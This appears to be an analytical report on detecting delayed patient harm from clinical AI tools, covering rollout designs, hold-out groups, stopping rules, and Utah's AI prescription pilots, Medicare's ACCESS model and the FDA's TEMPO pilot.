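In a staggered rollout, clinics start using the tool on different dates, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. If the order is random, researchers call this a *stepped-wedge* trial. Otherwise, the best-staffed or most enthusiastic clinics may go first, and their patients might have done better even without the tool.

Suppose two of ten clinics start immediately and two more start every three months. A serious fault would at first affect only two clinics, and the hospital can delay the next pair if something looks wrong. But the last pair starts after 12 months, so no patient can serve as a comparison for longer than that. If the harm takes 18 months to appear, every clinic will be using the tool before anyone sees it. Analysts also have to separate the tool's effect from other changes during the year.

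### Keeping a random group without the tool

A hospital can instead withhold the tool from a randomly chosen *hold-out* group for as long as it wants to look for harm. A small group lets most patients get a tool that may help them, but it greatly delays the detection of harm in the earlier example, where 200 patients start each month and the tool raises the 12-month event rate from 10% to 12%.

| Share of patients without the tool | Months until the result | Extra patients harmed among those enrolled |
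|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 77 |
| 20% | 69 | 183 |
| 10% | 112 | 359 |

These figures again assume 80% power. If ten health systems pooled their data, each could hold out only 10% of patients and still have an answer in about 22 months.

A hold-out comparison can fail if clinicians pick up habits from the tool and apply them to patients in both groups, which makes the groups look alike. Randomizing whole clinics reduces this problem but requires more patients. The comparison also weakens if the hospital gives the hold-out patients the tool before the harm has had time to appear.

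### Setting dates to re-examine each patient

Scheduled treatment reviews limit how long a mistake lasts, even if nobody knows that the tool caused it. If clinicians review a treatment every *r* months, and each review has an independent chance *c* of catching a mistake made at the start, the mistake lasts *r*/*c* months on average. With a 60% chance of catching it, the average is 5 months for quarterly reviews and 20 months for yearly ones.

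In practice, the chances of catching an error are often not independent. The 58-year-old man in the statin example saw a second doctor after a year, but she trusted the "low risk" entry in his notes. Reviewers who rely on the same wrong score are likely to repeat the mistake. A review is more useful if it includes information that the tool didn't supply, such as a new blood test.

Reviews also don't establish whether the tool harms patients overall. A doctor who finds a patient dizzy on day 90 may lower the dose without reporting the dizziness.

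### Writing stopping rules in advance

A stopping rule specifies a measure, a threshold and a person who must act. It is best to write it before launch, because afterwards staff have reorganized their work around the tool and may find reasons to dismiss a disappointing result. A hospital could adopt rules like these:

- If a patient has a serious reaction that the tool may have caused, physicians review every recommendation again until someone has investigated.
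- If patients with the tool do worse than the hold-out group by an agreed amount at a planned analysis, no new patients start with it.
- If the hospital doesn't know the 12-month outcomes of at least 90% of the first patients by month 15, no new patients start with it.
- Use ends on a fixed date unless a named person renews it.

The third rule is especially important when harm is delayed. Most stopping rules take effect only when harm is recorded, so a hospital that doesn't count strokes could keep using a tool that causes them.

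### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah has tried several of these ideas. Its AI office can agree to temporarily waive certain state rules so a company can test a product. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions there for $4. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a list of about 190 drugs, including ones for blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol.

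The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The AI checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, asks about side effects and other drugs, and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a physician. It can't start a drug or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out three phases of physician review. Physicians would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached the pharmacy and for the next 1,000 afterwards, then review 5 to 10% each month. The state later tightened the first phase, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office's approval, before moving to the next phase.

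Progress has been slow. Nonalgorithmic cites state data, published by the radio station KUER, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. If only completed requests count towards the 250, at most two groups of drugs could have reached the second phase.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate.

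The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the rate but never lower it. The physicians also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune it to approve more, but the tuned version would need to be tested again.

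The agreement lists the measures for each phase but sets no passing marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did set them for a later pilot by Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. An AI that physicians disagreed with 3% of the time would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test and almost no chance of passing the second. Doctronic's early agreement rate, whether 91% or 97%, would fail the first test.

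### Whether anyone measures those patients' health later

Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires the company to report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", which may leave out harm that a hospital treats without telling the company. The agreement also provides for a yearly review of "clinical outcomes" but doesn't define them. The new benchmarks for the third phase are patient satisfaction and speed. About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, and said most outcome measures would come in later phases (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

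In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot of AI prescription renewals, which it had learned about only after the launch. It warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment "for months or years". In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that the AI's agreement with physicians doesn't by itself establish safety, and that a renewal can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It opposed letting the AI work alone without independent evidence.

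The case of the 87-year-old woman with swollen ankles shows how such harm could happen. Diltiazem and furosemide, the first two drugs in her prescribing cascade, are both on the original drug list. An AI that found each prescription valid could keep renewing both, and a reviewing physician might agree each time.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy partly accepts this concern. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it also notes that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny, and that an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. For them, the alternative may be to run out of the drug. The office therefore recommended encouraging patients to share their records, without requiring it.

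The memo also proposed fixed review dates for some riskier drugs:

| Drug | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Physician visit around day 90, then a physician's review twice a year, with current laboratory results |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Physician visit on day 60, then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit on day 90 |

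These checks would catch some harm that a review of the renewal alone would miss, such as falling kidney function. They also weaken the office's claim that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state has since removed flecainide, which increased deaths after heart attacks in CAST, as the memo recommended.

### What reviewing 500 acne cases can rule out

Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its AI issues new prescriptions. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and treats adults with mild or moderate acne, using creams and other topical drugs from a short list. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In a second stage of 500 patients, physicians check each day's prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and in later stages they check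 a weekly sample. The state's FAQ describes a somewhat different schedule, in which two physicians approve each early prescription and the last stage uses monthly samples of at least 10%.

If physicians reviewed 500 prescriptions and found none dangerous, the rule of three would still allow a true rate of dangerous prescriptions of up to 0.6%. If they recognized only half of the dangerous ones, the limit would be 1.2%. The pilot's standard also allows some errors, since the FAQ requires at least 95% agreement and no failures of the rules that exclude unsuitable patients.

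These reviews show whether physicians would have prescribed the same thing, not whether patients get better. Their length also depends on the number of patients rather than the time elapsed. If 20 people a day signed up, the 600th would join on day 30, before many of the first patients could tell whether their treatment had worked.

Nolla does follow its patients, however, through weekly check-ins, and those who aren't improving go to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. This approach suits acne because patients can see it. The company also sends the state monthly reports that include any outcomes it has observed. But people often seek treatment when their skin is at its worst and would improve somewhat anyway, so a randomized comparison group would help. Dissatisfied patients may also cancel their subscriptions and disappear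 from the data, and following up with people who cancel would help with that.

An AI's success with acne would be weak evidence that it can handle drugs that prevent strokes. Suppose 500 patients took such a drug, and a faulty AI raised their 12-month event rate from 10% to 12%. They would have about 60 events instead of 50, but even without the fault, chance would produce 60 or more about one time in 12. Physicians who reviewed only the prescriptions wouldn't see any of those events.

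### Paying for results: Medicare's ACCESS model

Medicare's ten-year ACCESS model, which began in July 2026, pays organizations that use technology to manage chronic conditions. Part of the payment depends on patients' results over 12 months. When Medicare's administrators announced the model in December 2025, they described these measures:

- blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and blood sugar for heart, kidney and metabolic conditions
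- patients' own ratings of pain and function for chronic muscle and joint pain
- symptom questionnaires for depression and anxiety

A year is much longer than the Kenyan trial's 14 days, and pain and depression matter directly to patients. Blood sugar and blood pressure, however, are surrogate measures, so an AI that lowered blood sugar as aggressively as the ACCORD trial did could earn payments while more of its patients died. A blood-pressure target would also miss an older patient who falls because her pressure is now too low.

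Organizations could also earn payments for improvement they didn't cause. Suppose a woman's systolic pressure averages 142 but varies from day to day, and she enrols on a day when it is 150. Her next reading will probably be about eight points lower even if nobody treats her. An organization could exploit this variation by enrolling people after unusually high readings, or by repeating the final measurement until it got a good one. It could also avoid patients who are unlikely to improve.

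The payment rules compare patients with a target or with their own starting point, so they can't separate the effect of the care from improvement that would have happened anyway. Separating the two would require an evaluation with a comparison group, preferably a randomized one, because organizations and patients choose whether to take part. Medicare is unusually well placed to run such an evaluation because it pays for its patients' hospital stays wherever they happen, so it could count strokes and deaths for years after a company had lost touch with them.

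### Using devices before authorization: the FDA's TEMPO pilot

TEMPO, an FDA pilot, lets selected manufacturers supply certain digital health devices for use in ACCESS before the FDA has authorized them. The agency agrees not to enforce some of its requirements, and the manufacturers collect and report data on how the devices perform. When it announced the pilot, the FDA planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas.

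This could produce evidence from ordinary patients sooner than a conventional trial before release. But it exposes patients to the device before that evidence exists, and the manufacturer collects the data on its own product. If the data cover only device failures and 12 months of blood pressure readings, the FDA could authorize a device without learning whether it prevents strokes. A manufacturer that assigned the device to patients at random and agreed to let Medicare count their later hospital admissions would provide much better evidence.

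### The longest harm each scheme could detect, and who can stop it

| Scheme | Longest harm it could detect | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic's renewals | Wrong renewals within weeks; later harm only if the company hears of it or a review date reveals it | The state's AI office or the company |
| Nolla's acne prescriptions | Acne that fails to improve, for up to a year | The state's AI office or the company |
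| ACCESS | Worse results on the payment measures after 12 months; strokes and deaths over several years if Medicare compares its payment records | Medicare |
| TEMPO | As long as the manufacturer, or Medicare, follows the patients | The FDA or the manufacturer |

In Utah, the people who warned of delayed harm couldn't stop the pilot. Eleven of the Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed a letter asking for a suspension. The state refused the next day, noting that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). The two sides have since formed a working group. The state's AI office can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, but its duties include both fostering innovation and protecting the public.

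The office has one strict stopping rule for pilots like Nolla's. Companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. The rule makes sense for an allergic reaction, but a heart attack two years after the prescription is unlikely to trigger it.

Utah's agreements also expire after 12 months unless the state extends them. By then, only patients who joined on the first day will have been followed for a full year, and someone who joined in the tenth month will have been followed for two or three months. The state could make any extension depend on following the first year's patients for another year, including those who have stopped using the service.
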